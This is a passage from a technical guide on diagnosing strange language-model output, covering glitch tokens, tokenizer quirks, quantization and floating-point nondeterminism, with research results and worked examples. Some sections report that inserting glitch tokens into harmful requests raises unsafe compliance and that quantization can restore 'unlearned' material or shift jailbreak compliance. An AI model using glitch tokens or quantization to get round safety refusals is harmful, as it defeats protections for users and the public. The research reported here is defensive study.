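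If the odd behaviour disappears under most of the alternative segmentations, it depends on how the tokenizer split the text. Miscounted letters, wrong sums and glitch tokens could all show this pattern. If the behaviour persists under every segmentation, the split is an unlikely cause, and the prompt's wording or the model's weights are more likely ones. New mistakes that appear only under unusual segmentations are weak evidence about the original fault, because even the most robust model that Zheng and colleagues tested lost some accuracy under such segmentations.

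## Check the vocabulary: glitch tokens

A prompt can have the right template and the canonical tokenization and still contain a token the model can't handle. In early 2023, when people asked ChatGPT to repeat the string " SolidGoldMagikarp", it answered "distribute". The tokenizer had correctly encoded the string, including its leading space, as a single token in its vocabulary, but the model had almost no training on that token.

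### Why a vocabulary contains tokens the model barely knows

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model. They run a program on a collection of text that repeatedly merges the most common adjacent pair of units into a new token, until the vocabulary reaches the planned size. Then they freeze the vocabulary and train the model, usually on a much larger collection that they have filtered differently. A string that was common in the first collection gets its own token, which stays in the vocabulary even if the string hardly appears in the second.

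A language model looks up each token's values in a table called the embedding, whose rows start out with small random values. Training adjusts a token's row when the token appears in the training text. If a token never appears, its row either keeps its random values or shrinks towards zero, depending on whether the developers apply weight decay, a common technique that makes weights slightly smaller at every step. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay setting of 0.1, for example, each step multiplies an unused row by 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps the values are about 5% of their original size. Either way, the later layers receive values they were never trained to process.

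Byte-pair encoding also creates rare tokens by itself, because it merges shorter units into longer ones but keeps the shorter ones in the vocabulary, even if they almost never occur alone. For example, GPT-2's vocabulary has " practition" as well as " practitioner" and " practitioners". In OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data, " practition" appears only 13 times, mostly in misspellings.

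### The discovery in GPT-2 and GPT-3

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, found glitch tokens by accident. They were grouping the 50,257 tokens used by both GPT-2 and GPT-3 by how similar their embeddings were, and they looked up the token nearest the centre of each group to see what the group was about. The same few strings, including " TheNitromeFan" and "cloneembedreportprint", kept coming up even though they had nothing to do with their groups. Many of these tokens lay unusually close to the average of all the embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the smallest embeddings.

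Rumbelow and Watkins then asked an instruction-following version of GPT-3, with the temperature at zero, to repeat each token. It got a few thousand wrong. They gave those to ChatGPT to copy in lists of 50, which left 374 that neither model handled properly. They judged about 241 of these to be "merely confused". For example, ChatGPT copied "bsite" as "website", a sensible guess for a fragment that rarely stands alone. They called the other 133 or so "truly weird". GPT-3 repeated " DevOnline" as "dog" and responded to "StreamerBot" with "You're a jerk." Its other responses included claims not to have heard the question and unrelated words spelled out letter by letter.

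The request was harmless, and GPT-3 could repeat most of the vocabulary. But an observer who saw only that last exchange might have concluded that GPT-3 tended to be hostile.

Many of the strings came from web pages that few people would choose for training a language model. SolidGoldMagikarp and TheNitromeFan were users of a Reddit forum whose members count upwards, one number per post. "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" seems to come from the internal code of a shopping site. Others come from the log files of computer games or from Puzzle & Dragons, a Japanese mobile game. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that such pages were in the text used to build the tokenizer but not in the model's more carefully selected training text. They offered this as a possible and partial explanation, and later work on models with public training data supports it.

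They also noticed that many of these tokens produced different answers in different runs, even at temperature zero, where a sampler should always pick the same token. They guessed that the model is so uncertain after a glitch token that several continuations have almost equal logits, and tiny rounding errors then determine which one is chosen. If so, a strange answer can come partly from the weights, which give no continuation a clear lead, and partly from rounding in the arithmetic.

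### Finding under-trained tokens in the weights

Testing a whole vocabulary by hand is slow. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) automated the search for glitch tokens in models with public weights, using two measurements based on how training affects tokens absent from the training data.

One measure that can help find glitch tokens is the length, or norm, of a token's row in the embedding table, which is the square root of the sum of its squared values. If weight decay has been shrinking an unused row since training began, its norm will be close to zero.

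The other uses the unembedding, the table that turns the model's final values into logits. Training changes all of its rows at every step, because softmax compares all the logits with each other. If h stands for the model's final values at some position and pᵢ for the probability it gives token i, the change to that token's row is proportional to

(yᵢ − pᵢ) · h

where yᵢ is 1 if token i really came next in the training text and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every step subtracts a little of h from its row. The same thing happens to all the other absent tokens, and their rows end up pointing in much the same direction.

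To find that direction, Land and Bartolo start with some tokens that they know are unused, such as single bytes that never occur in valid text. They average the rows of these tokens to get a reference u and compute, for each row eᵢ,

dᵢ = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

The cosine distance is 0 if the row points in the same direction as the reference and 1 if the two are at right angles, so a small value is suspicious. Land and Bartolo rely on this measure for models that use one table for both embedding and unembedding. The norm is a poor guide in those models because even an unused token's row changes at every training step.

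They then tested the most suspicious 2% of each vocabulary by prompting. One prompt gave the model a long run of identical examples in which a device repeats the token, and the model had to produce the next repetition. They counted a token as a confirmed glitch token if the model gave it a probability below 1% on every prompt. They checked the method on OLMo, whose training data is public, and the measurements closely tracked how often each token had appeared in that data. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 of OLMo's testable tokens. Of the 191 that failed, 175 were in the suspicious 2%.

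Their results also support the explanation in terms of mismatched text. Four of the models they tested have vocabularies of about 50,000 entries and two tokenizers between them:

| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | its own | 67 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | its own, built from the model's training data | 10 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's | 178 |

In both pairs, the model that borrowed a tokenizer has far more under-trained tokens than the model the tokenizer was built for. " SolidGoldMagikarp" is confirmed as under-trained in GPT-J but not in GPT-2. The models also differ in other ways, so the table isn't a controlled experiment, but it shows the pattern the explanation predicts.

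Across the models, the confirmed tokens usually made up between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary. The tokenizer alone doesn't determine how many there are. Google's Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B share the same vocabulary of 256,000 entries, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 3,161 tokens in Gemma 2B and 800 in Gemma 7B.

A single document can put a junk token in a vocabulary. The developers of StarCoder2, a programming model, published the text they used to build its tokenizer, so Land and Bartolo could trace several tokens to their sources. One group of long tokens came from a file that uses "Lorem ipsum" text without spaces to show how long a Java variable name can be. The token "Ostschwizertütsch", a name for the Swiss German of eastern Switzerland, came from a file of Wordle solutions sorted by dialect.

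Outsiders can't take these measurements on a model whose weights are private, but they can try strings that fail in an open model with the same tokenizer. Land and Bartolo disguised theirs as passwords in a piece of Python code and asked each model to reformat the code without changing them. OpenAI's models from before GPT-4o got many of the strings wrong and then couldn't tell their wrong copies from the originals. (Strings like these can also give away which base model a company has built on.)

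### Odd tokens in gpt-oss and GPT-5

Glitch tokens still occur in recent models. Tang and colleagues cite reports of them in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and researchers can examine one recent vocabulary more closely using the weights of gpt-oss.

Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, measured the norm of every row in the gpt-oss embedding. About 936 rows stand out with norms of around 2. They make up roughly 0.5% of the vocabulary, which fits Land and Bartolo's usual range. Thirteen of these tokens are single bytes, one is an odd sequence of bytes, and the rest are reserved special tokens that OpenAI apparently never used in training. Ordinary text would seldom produce any of them.

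Checking for low norms therefore misses the tokens most likely to trouble a user. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes the tokenizer as an extension of GPT-4o's, and according to Finke, all of OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5 use that vocabulary. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", the Abkhaz word for "population". It answered with a Malayalam word that means "people", which is close in meaning but written in a different script. One example can't prove much, but it suggests that GPT-5 learned roughly what the token means during training without learning how to write it.

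Many of the strange tokens in gpt-oss have embeddings with unusually high norms. They include Chinese phrases from gambling and adult websites, Abkhaz words, Thai football terms and the name of a small district in Bangkok. If these tokens had never appeared in training, weight decay should have made their embeddings as short as those of the reserved tokens. Their embeddings also lie far from the average, whereas those of the tokens Rumbelow and Watkins found lay close to it.

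At least some of these tokens appeared in training. Finke took the 50 Chinese tokens with the highest norms and asked the GPT-5 and gpt-oss models, four times each, to translate them and name their language. The models reliably recognised some tokens and never recognised others. Claude 4 always answered correctly, so the strings weren't too obscure for a language model. The tokens that OpenAI's models recognised also tended to have more search results on GitHub, with a rank correlation of 0.448, which hints that some of the training data may have come from there.

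A few appearances in training would explain why these rows didn't shrink to almost nothing, but it is still unclear why they are longer than the rows of ordinary words. One reader of Finke's article objected that many influences affect a norm, and that the argument from weight decay assumes separate tables for embedding and unembedding. OpenAI's parameter count shows that gpt-oss does have two tables, but OpenAI hasn't published how it applied weight decay. Land and Bartolo found that some developers shrink every row at each step, some shrink only the rows of tokens that have just appeared, and some don't apply weight decay to the embedding at all. A low norm in gpt-oss could therefore be a starting value that never changed.

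Measuring the weights is a good way to find candidate glitch tokens when you know something about how the model was trained. You still have to test a particular string on the model to learn whether it causes trouble.

### How many tokens fail depends on the test

In work published in October 2026, Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models on three tasks: repeating the string exactly, spelling it character by character, and counting its characters. They call a token a glitch token if the model fails any of the three. By this standard, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of Qwen3.8-27B's. Mistral-7B has the smallest vocabulary of the ten and the highest rate, 19.50%.

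Land and Bartolo confirmed 556 tokens in Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues list 22,026, about forty times as many, for Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly newer model with a vocabulary of the same size. Most of that gap must come from differences between the tests.

Counting characters is the most doubtful of the three tasks, since models also miscount the letters of words they know well. Tang and colleagues recalculated their results under narrower definitions:

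| A glitch token fails | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 10,049 (7.8%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 13,488 (10.5%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| repetition, spelling or counting | 22,026 (17.2%) | 15,878 (12.4%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

About a quarter of the smaller Llama's glitch tokens and a fifth of Qwen's fail only the counting task. Defining glitch tokens as those a model can't repeat lowers the rates to 9.1% and 6.8%.

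Tang and colleagues defend the counting task because each model passes it for at least 80% of its vocabulary, so the failures can't just reflect a general inability to count. That is fair, but a model that counts well in short, common words and badly in long, rare ones would give the same result, and few people would call all those long words glitches. Of the two Llama models, which share a vocabulary, the larger has 28% fewer glitch tokens than the smaller under the broad definition, but only 14% fewer if repetition is the only test. The spelling and counting tasks therefore seem to measure general skill to some extent, as well as problems with particular tokens.

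Even the figures for repetition are far above Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues asked each model once and required an exact copy, whereas Land and Bartolo gave it many examples to imitate and counted only tokens that remained almost impossible to produce. Fragments like "bsite" could easily fail Tang's test and pass Land and Bartolo's. So a model may have a few hundred tokens that it practically can't write and ten thousand or more that it sometimes copies wrongly, and a quoted rate is hard to interpret without knowing which kind it counts.

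Most requests contain no glitch tokens. Tang and colleagues found one in only 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks, though the share was 7.6% in a set of programming problems. The tokens cause problems when the answer depends on the string itself. Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 glitch tokens from each of five models by asking the models to answer a question about something with the token in its name, copy the token, and complete a piece of code that used it. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. In another example, when the prompt contained "fortawesome", the name of an icon library, a model described a game about building forts. It described the library correctly when the prompt contained "fort awesome".

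### Repairing a token without changing the model

One way to repair a glitch token is to delete the merge rule that creates it, so that the tokenizer leaves the string in smaller, more familiar pieces. When Tang and colleagues tried this on two models, it fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens in Llama-3.1-8B and 40.73% in Qwen3.8-27B.

It also did more harm than good, because longer tokens may depend on the deleted rule. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, "thin" can form only after "i" and "n" have joined, so deleting the rule for "in" also removes "thin". In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token and "Infrastructure" is a normal one built from it. Without the rule for "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model fails a test it used to pass. In Llama, the deletions repaired about 8,100 tokens but broke about 10,300, raising the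 overall failure rate from 17.17% to 18.91%. Qwen's rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

Their own method, GlitchPatch, leaves the merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer finishes, it replaces the number of each known glitch token with the numbers of other tokens that spell the same text. "Infrastructure" keeps its own token because GlitchPatch replaces "rastructure" only where it is a token in the final sequence.

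A string may have dozens of possible replacements, and GlitchPatch searches for a good one in advance. It considers the ways to build the string out of normal tokens, uses a quick estimate to pick the eight most promising, and tries these in full prompts. A replacement has to pass three basic checks, and twelve further questions then give it a score:

U = F/12 − 2 · R/P − 0.02 · A/8

Here P is the number of questions the model answered correctly with the original token, F is the number of failures the replacement fixes, R is the number of correct answers it spoils, and A is the number of tokens it adds. Suppose the model got six questions right with the original token, and a three-token replacement fixes five failures and spoils one correct answer. Then U = 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.04/8, or about 0.08, just above the minimum of 0.05. If the replacement spoiled two correct answers, U would be negative.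 The best candidate must also pass four new questions before it goes into the replacement table.

GlitchPatch fixed an average of 85.10% of the glitch tokens across the ten models and cut the mean failure rate from 14.88% to 2.27%. The best of three rival methods that change the model's internals fixed 70.73%. Normal tokens can't get worse in these tests because GlitchPatch never replaces them.

The choice of replacement made a large difference. In the three models where Tang and colleagues tried simpler rules, undoing the last merge fixed between 38% and 44% of glitch tokens, and splitting them into single characters or bytes fixed at most 54%. Models tolerate unusual tokenizations in general, but evidently not every tokenization of every string. About 5% of Qwen's glitch tokens can't be replaced at all, because they are single bytes or other short units that nothing else in the vocabulary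 can spell.

The 85% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because GlitchPatch chooses replacements using the same three kinds of task as the final test, though with different wording. On the questions about names, copying and code, average accuracy rose from 45.2% to 67.8%, a big improvement that still leaves almost a third of the answers wrong. The table is also specific to one set of weights, so a host has to rebuild it after every update.

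Glitch tokens can affect whether a model refuses a harmful request. Tang and colleagues inserted them into 1,000 harmful requests for each model, and the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. After GlitchPatch replaced the tokens, leaving the weights and the text unchanged, the rate fell to 6.1%.

### Why a glitch token is a learned anomaly

When a model turns "SolidGoldMagikarp" into "distribute", every part of the service may be working as specified. The error comes from the values that training left in the embedding tables and from how later layers use them.

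A glitch token's behaviour is a learned anomaly because it comes from the trained weights, even though the model learned too little about the token. A host that adds GlitchPatch changes the configuration, which improves the served model but leaves the underlying model's function unchanged.

A tokenizer bug can produce the same symptom as a glitch token. Land and Bartolo found that Gemma's tokenizer was splitting HTML tags that have their own tokens, and Google's team released a fix after they reported it. If a model fails on a string because the tokenizer produced the wrong tokens, its weights may still handle the correct tokens well.

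### Testing a suspect string

1. Look at the token IDs that went into the model, as in the previous section, and check which tokens cover the string. Keep the surrounding text when you do this. A space, a quotation mark or a capital letter can change the tokens, and " SolidGoldMagikarp" without its space is a different input. If the string consists of several common tokens, a glitch token is unlikely.

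2. Ask the model to repeat the string, with greedy sampling and several wordings. Include some equally odd strings made of common tokens as a control. Placing them all in a list of code values, as Land and Bartolo did, makes it less likely that the model will correct the spelling or comment on the content. If it also fails on the control strings, the task or the prompt is probably at fault. Don't rely on counting or spelling, which go wrong for many ordinary words.

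3. Replace the suspicious token with other tokens that spell the same text, leave everything else alone, and try several replacements. If most of them cure the problem, the token is very likely the cause. If none does, the result is less informative, because some glitch tokens have no good replacement. An outsider who can send only text can put a space or hyphen in the middle of the string, but that changes the text as well as the tokens and gives weaker evidence.

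4. If the weights are public, compare the token's embedding norm and its unembedding direction with those of tokens that are known to be unused. A close match supports the diagnosis. A normal or high norm doesn't rule it out, as the tokens in gpt-oss show.

5. Run the original token IDs through the developer's reference implementation. If it makes the same mistake, the anomaly is in the weights, and anyone who serves the model faithfully will reproduce it. If it repeats the string correctly, the string has only exposed a problem somewhere else in the service, and the host's copy of the weights is the next thing to check.

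## Check the weights: what quantization changes

Two services that offer the same open model may be running different weights. Memory is expensive, so hosts often quantize models, storing or computing their numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 shrinks a model to about a quarter of its size. Quantization is normally a configuration change, and anyone investigating odd output needs to know how much it alters the model's behaviour.

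### Rounding weights to four bits

A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Symmetric quantization, a common scheme, uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. A scale s connects these numbers to the weights, and *DurableUn* (2026) gives the usual rule for choosing it:

s = (largest absolute weight) / 7

The software divides each weight by s, rounds the result to the nearest whole number, and stores that number along with s. When the model runs, the software multiplies the stored number by s to recover an approximate weight. For example, if the weights are 0.12, −0.40, 0.03 and 0.70, the largest is 0.70, so s is 0.1.

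| Weight | Divided by 0.1 | Stored | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.1 |
| −0.40 | −4 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 7 | 0.7 |

No error can exceed half a step, which here is 0.05. If the 0.70 were an outlier of 7.0 instead, the scale would become 1. The other three weights would then be only 0.12, −0.40 and 0.03 of a step, and all of them would round to 0. Eight bits would keep them from rounding to 0, because the software could count from −127 to 127. Then s would be about 0.055, and the weights would come back as roughly 0.11, −0.39, 0.06 and 7.0.

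### Outliers, activations and the attention cache

The simplest remedy for outliers is grouping. The software divides the weights into groups of, say, 32, 64 or 128 and gives each group its own scale, so an outlier can only harm its own group. If the 7.0 were in a different group from the three small weights, the small weights would come back as about 0.11, −0.40 and 0.06 even at 4 bits. The extra scales take up space. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared formats in which "4-bit" weights take 4.5 bits each in groups of 64 and 5 bits each in groups of 32.

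Other remedies use sample text to find which errors matter. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes two popular ones. AWQ identifies the weights that most affect the model's output on typical text and rescales them so that they lose less in rounding. GPTQ works through the model layer by layer to keep each layer's output close to the original. Some newer methods rotate the values, which spreads an outlier's size over many of them.

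Hosts can also quantize the activations and the attention cache. Activations are the values that pass from layer to layer. They depend on the text, so their rounding errors do too, whereas a rounded weight is wrong by the same amount on every request. The attention cache stores values from earlier tokens so that the model needn't recompute them, and an error in a stored value can affect every later token that attends to it. The label "4-bit model" can mean W4A16, which has 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, or W4A4KV4, in which the weights, activations and cache all have 4 bits.

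*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested LLM.int8(), which rounds most activations to 8 bits and handles the outliers in a separate 16-bit calculation. Rearranging which questions shared a batch changed between 0.8% and 6.4% of the answers in six small models, which was 57–119% of the number that changed when the models went from 16 bits to 8. With NF4, a 4-bit format that rounds only the weights, rearranging the batch changed at most 0.4% of answers. Rounding the activations seems to amplify the tiny arithmetic differences that batching causes.

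### Answers that flip while the average stays put

Quantization often lowers average scores only slightly. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) describes 8-bit floating-point weights and activations as "essentially lossless". Models lost an average of 1–3% per task with 8-bit integers, and did about as well with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations.

Average accuracy can stay steady even when many individual answers change. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared 16-bit models with copies made by six quantization schemes on seven tasks. Average accuracy moved by no more than 2%, yet up to 13.6% of the answers flipped from right to wrong or wrong to right. Only a scheme with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips.

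Many wrong answers become right because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, and small errors are more likely to overturn a narrow lead. When Llama-2-70B answered questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the probability of its preferred option exceeded that of the runner-up by an average of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Under one 4-bit scheme, 5.0% of the model's right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

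Suppose the model had started with 600 right answers out of 1,000. Then 30 right answers would change, and so would about 53 wrong ones. If 40% of those 53 changed to the correct option, 21 answers would become right. Accuracy would fall by only 0.9 points, although 51 answers had switched between right and wrong.

Dutta and colleagues call flips only a warning, because flips may not make the model visibly worse at a particular task. But they found problems when they read longer replies from Llama-2-70B. When asked to start every sentence with an A, the 4-bit copy instead capitalised the second word of each sentence. They judged selected examples subjectively, so their findings don't show how common such lapses are.

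Felicio (2026) has since found a simple way to predict how many of a model's next-token choices will change, described in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. It uses total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If quantization moved "Lima", "The" and "Cusco" from 72%, 27% and 1% to 68%, 30% and 2%, the total variation would be (4 + 3 + 1)/2, or 4 percentage points. Felicio ran 802 altered copies of 19 models on the same text as the originals. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically about 1.05 times the average total variation, so an average of 4 points means that roughly one choice in 25 changes. It doesn't mean that the new choices are worse.

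Developers more often report KL divergence, another measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. It is harder to interpret, because the same value corresponded to about four times as many changed choices for some models and texts as for others.

### Long reasoning, long documents and other languages

A model that reasons at length generates thousands of tokens before it answers, so it has more chances to make an error. Lotfi and colleagues found that 4-bit weights largely preserved the accuracy of five reasoning models, but 3-bit weights could reduce it sharply. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 85.6% on a set of 500 maths problems at 16 bits and 47.0% after 3-bit AWQ. Its reasoning also grew from about 5,200 tokens per problem to 23,400. A model with 14 billion parameters lost only 4% on average after 3-bit AWQ.

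At 3 bits, the small model often found the right answer and then abandoned it. Such cases rose from 19 to 139 and made up 52% of the 3-bit copy's errors. The copy differed most from the original at points where the original was already uncertain, and there it tended to choose words like "Wait" and "But", which opened new lines of reasoning. Lotfi and colleagues lowered the logits of 50 such tokens, which shortened the reasoning by 12–23% on average and usually kept or improved the accuracy. The same model at 16 bits abandoned right answers far less often, but someone who saw only the 3-bit transcripts might have decided that the model lacked confidence.

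Rounding a model's memory can have a similar effect. Some newer models keep a running summary of the text, called a recurrent state, instead of a full attention cache. *STEPQuant* (2026) reports that when a Kimi model's recurrent state was rounded to 4 bits under a uniform scheme, the model wrote about 63,400 tokens per problem on a maths competition, close to its limit of 65,536, and got nearly every problem wrong.

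Long documents need a separate test, because a model that handles a short prompt well may still miss information far back in a long one. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) treats input length as a separate factor and estimates whether the effect of each quantization method depends on it. A test that uses only short prompts can't detect that dependence.

The effects of quantization in languages other than English depend heavily on the task and the method. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) measured average accuracy losses for one 7-billion-parameter model of 0.80 points with a 4-bit method called AutoRound, 2.53 with AWQ and 3.39 with GPTQ. But AWQ and GPTQ more often preserved or improved the model's consistency in the language of its reasoning. Quantization may therefore be the reason a model starts reasoning in the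 wrong language, but switching to the method that best preserves accuracy won't necessarily fix it.

*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (2026) found that quantization lowered scores more on Bangla tests that need reasoning than on reading comprehension. *The Multilingual Quantization Tax* (2026) found that small models lost more on translated questions than on questions originally written in the language being tested. One 4-billion-parameter model lost only 1 point on questions originally written in Swahili. The paper infers that quantization preserves the model's knowledge of a language but damages the internal process that translates questions into English. The scores fit that explanation, but confirming it would require examining the network's internals.

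### Refusals can move in either direction

A change in what a model refuses is easy to mistake for a change in its values. Kaya tested 4-bit copies of three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safeguards) at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. Qwen2.5-3B moved the other way in a separate stress test of its refusals, where its rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either test.

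Kaya then tested whether any errors of that size would have the same effect. Random and shuffled errors as large as the real ones shifted the two affected models in both directions, and the shifts averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reversed the estimated shift in both models, though neither reversed result was significant by itself. So the cause seems to be the particular pattern of rounding errors in each copy. Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit format that rounds differently, shifted neither model.

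This would explain why studies of quantization and safety disagree so much. It also means that the usual quality checks can miss a problem. When Kaya applied only half of the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B, the model's probabilities for ordinary text barely changed, but its rate of compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. These are small models, and larger ones may change less.

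Abbas and colleagues studied eight even smaller models, with under 2 billion parameters. Quantizing them to 4 bits raised their rate of harmful compliance by an estimated 2.6 points on average. The estimate assumes that people would label similar responses the same way at both precisions, and the sample of labels was too small to test that assumption well.

### "Unlearned" knowledge that comes back

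Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as a copyrighted book. Retraining it from scratch is expensive, so they use "unlearning", brief extra training that makes the model bad at reproducing the material. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, found that rounding the weights to 4 bits can undo it. With methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, models retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before rounding and 83% after.

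In one experiment they tried to remove the Harry Potter novels. The scores show how closely each model's continuations matched the books' text:

| Model | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| After one unlearning method | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | not given | 13.6 |

The last row is a control. Rounding didn't give the retrained model any knowledge of the novels, so the knowledge in the row above must have survived from the original.

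The knowledge survives because unlearning changes the weights very little. Zhang and colleagues note that these methods use learning rates of about 0.00001 or smaller, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained with rates of up to 0.0003. In the worked example, suppose unlearning moves the weight from 0.12 to 0.13. At 4 bits the scale is 0.1, so both values round to 0.1 and the edit disappears. At 8 bits the scale is about 0.0055, so they round to different values, 22 and 24 times the scale. If most of the edits disappear this way, the rounded model is nearly the same as a rounded copy of the original.

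A small edit can survive quantization if the weight was already close enough to a rounding boundary to cross it. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) proposes measuring the share of edited weights whose rounded value changes. Its method makes larger changes in fewer layers to raise that share.

*DurableUn* found the same pattern across several unlearning methods. Forgotten content returned when models were quantized to 4 bits, but not to 8. The method that produced the most forgetting had the largest relative recovery. Its score rose by a factor of 18.9, partly because it started at only 0.008.

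Zhang and colleagues proposed SURE, a fix that makes bigger changes to the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. It cut the 4-bit score in the table from 75.6 to 16.4, but the model's score on related material it was supposed to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5.

Later papers report better compromises between lasting unlearning and retained ability. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes less recovery of unlearned material than with standard methods under both AWQ and GPTQ, with little or no loss of the knowledge meant to be kept. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent recovery at 4 or 8 bits, though the 4-bit copies lost some general ability. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the 4-bit scores stayed below or close to those of a model retrained without the material. The inventors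 were testing their own methods, but the results suggest that quantization doesn't have to undo unlearning.

### When the low-precision version is the original

The comparisons so far have treated a 16-bit model as the reference and its quantized copy as the possible source of errors. But the released gpt-oss weights are themselves quantized. OpenAI rounded the expert weights, which make up more than 90% of the parameters, to a format called MXFP4. It did the later stages of training with that rounding in place, so the model could adapt to it.

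MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per weight. Each weight has 4 bits, and every block of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale. The scale is always a power of two, and the available values are unevenly spaced: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. The four weights from the worked example would normally get a scale of 0.125 and become 0.125, −0.375, 0 and 0.75. (The published file size fits this. About 114.7 billion weights at 4.25 bits and 2.1 billion at 16 bits come to 60.7 GiB, and OpenAI gives 60.8.)

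A host can load these weights into a 16-bit format, which represents every value exactly. The copy takes more than three times the memory and is no more accurate. Converting the weights to a different 4-bit format also produces a "4-bit gpt-oss", but it changes the model because it rounds numbers that OpenAI has already rounded. With symmetric quantization, for instance, the 0.125 above would become about 0.107.

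### Comparing two precisions fairly

You can test whether quantization causes an odd behaviour by running the reference and quantized models on the same prompts and comparing their outputs prompt by prompt. Both runs need the same token IDs and greedy sampling, so that only the precision differs. The test requires both sets of weights, so it can't settle users' suspicions that a provider has secretly quantized a private model.

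Kaya's test of Llama-3.2-3B shows what to record. The published totals imply these counts for the 400 jailbreak prompts:

| | 4-bit copy complied | 4-bit copy did not |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model complied | 126 | 54 |
| 16-bit model did not | 13 | 207 |

If b is the number of prompts where only the reference complied, c the number where only the copy did, and n the total, then

change in the mean = (c − b) / n

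flip rate = (b + c) / n

Here the mean fell by 10.3 points (41/400), and 16.8% of the outcomes (67/400) flipped. If 34 of the flips had gone one way and 33 the other, the mean would have barely changed, and a report that gave only the mean would not have shown the flips.

McNemar's test, the standard check for paired results like these, looks only at the flips. If quantization had no overall direction, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. A split as uneven as 54 to 13 would then happen less than once in a million tries, so the shift is very unlikely to be chance. (How many prompts you need depends on the size of the effect you want to detect.)

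Some flips will occur for reasons that have little to do with low precision. Running the reference twice shows how much it varies by itself, and an 8-bit copy provides a second control. In Kaya's stress test, 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3–10% of replies without significantly changing the overall rate, so one changed reply is weak evidence against a 4-bit copy. If the copy quantizes activations, the comparison also needs identical batches.

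The scoring also needs checking by hand. Abbas and colleagues found that a list of refusal phrases missed one model family's refusals because the models output a curly apostrophe. They also found that 4-bit quantization appeared to raise a model's accuracy by 9.8 points or lower it by 13.6, depending on how they scored the same multiple-choice questions.

If the odd behaviour appears at both precisions, quantization is probably not the cause. If it appears reliably but only in the 4-bit copy, the next test is a copy made with a different 4-bit method. If the behaviour disappears in the new copy, the cause is rounding errors specific to the first one, and the host can switch to the new copy.

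Sometimes the conversion has failed. Kaya's GPTQ copy of Qwen2.5-3B gave the typical token of a normal reply a probability about 11,000 times lower than the original model did, while an AWQ copy of the same size lowered it by about 8%. The GPTQ copy has an execution fault, and the host should discard it.

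## Check the arithmetic: why identical requests get different answers

Two people who send the Peru question may get different answers, "Lima" and "The capital is Lima", even with a greedy sampler, matching token IDs and sound weights. The difference comes from rounding and from how a server shares its chips among users, so the checks described so far would not detect it.

### Rounding makes the order of additions matter

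Models store values as floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets their scale. Thinking Machines gives a decimal example with three significant digits. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, but this format can store only 1250.

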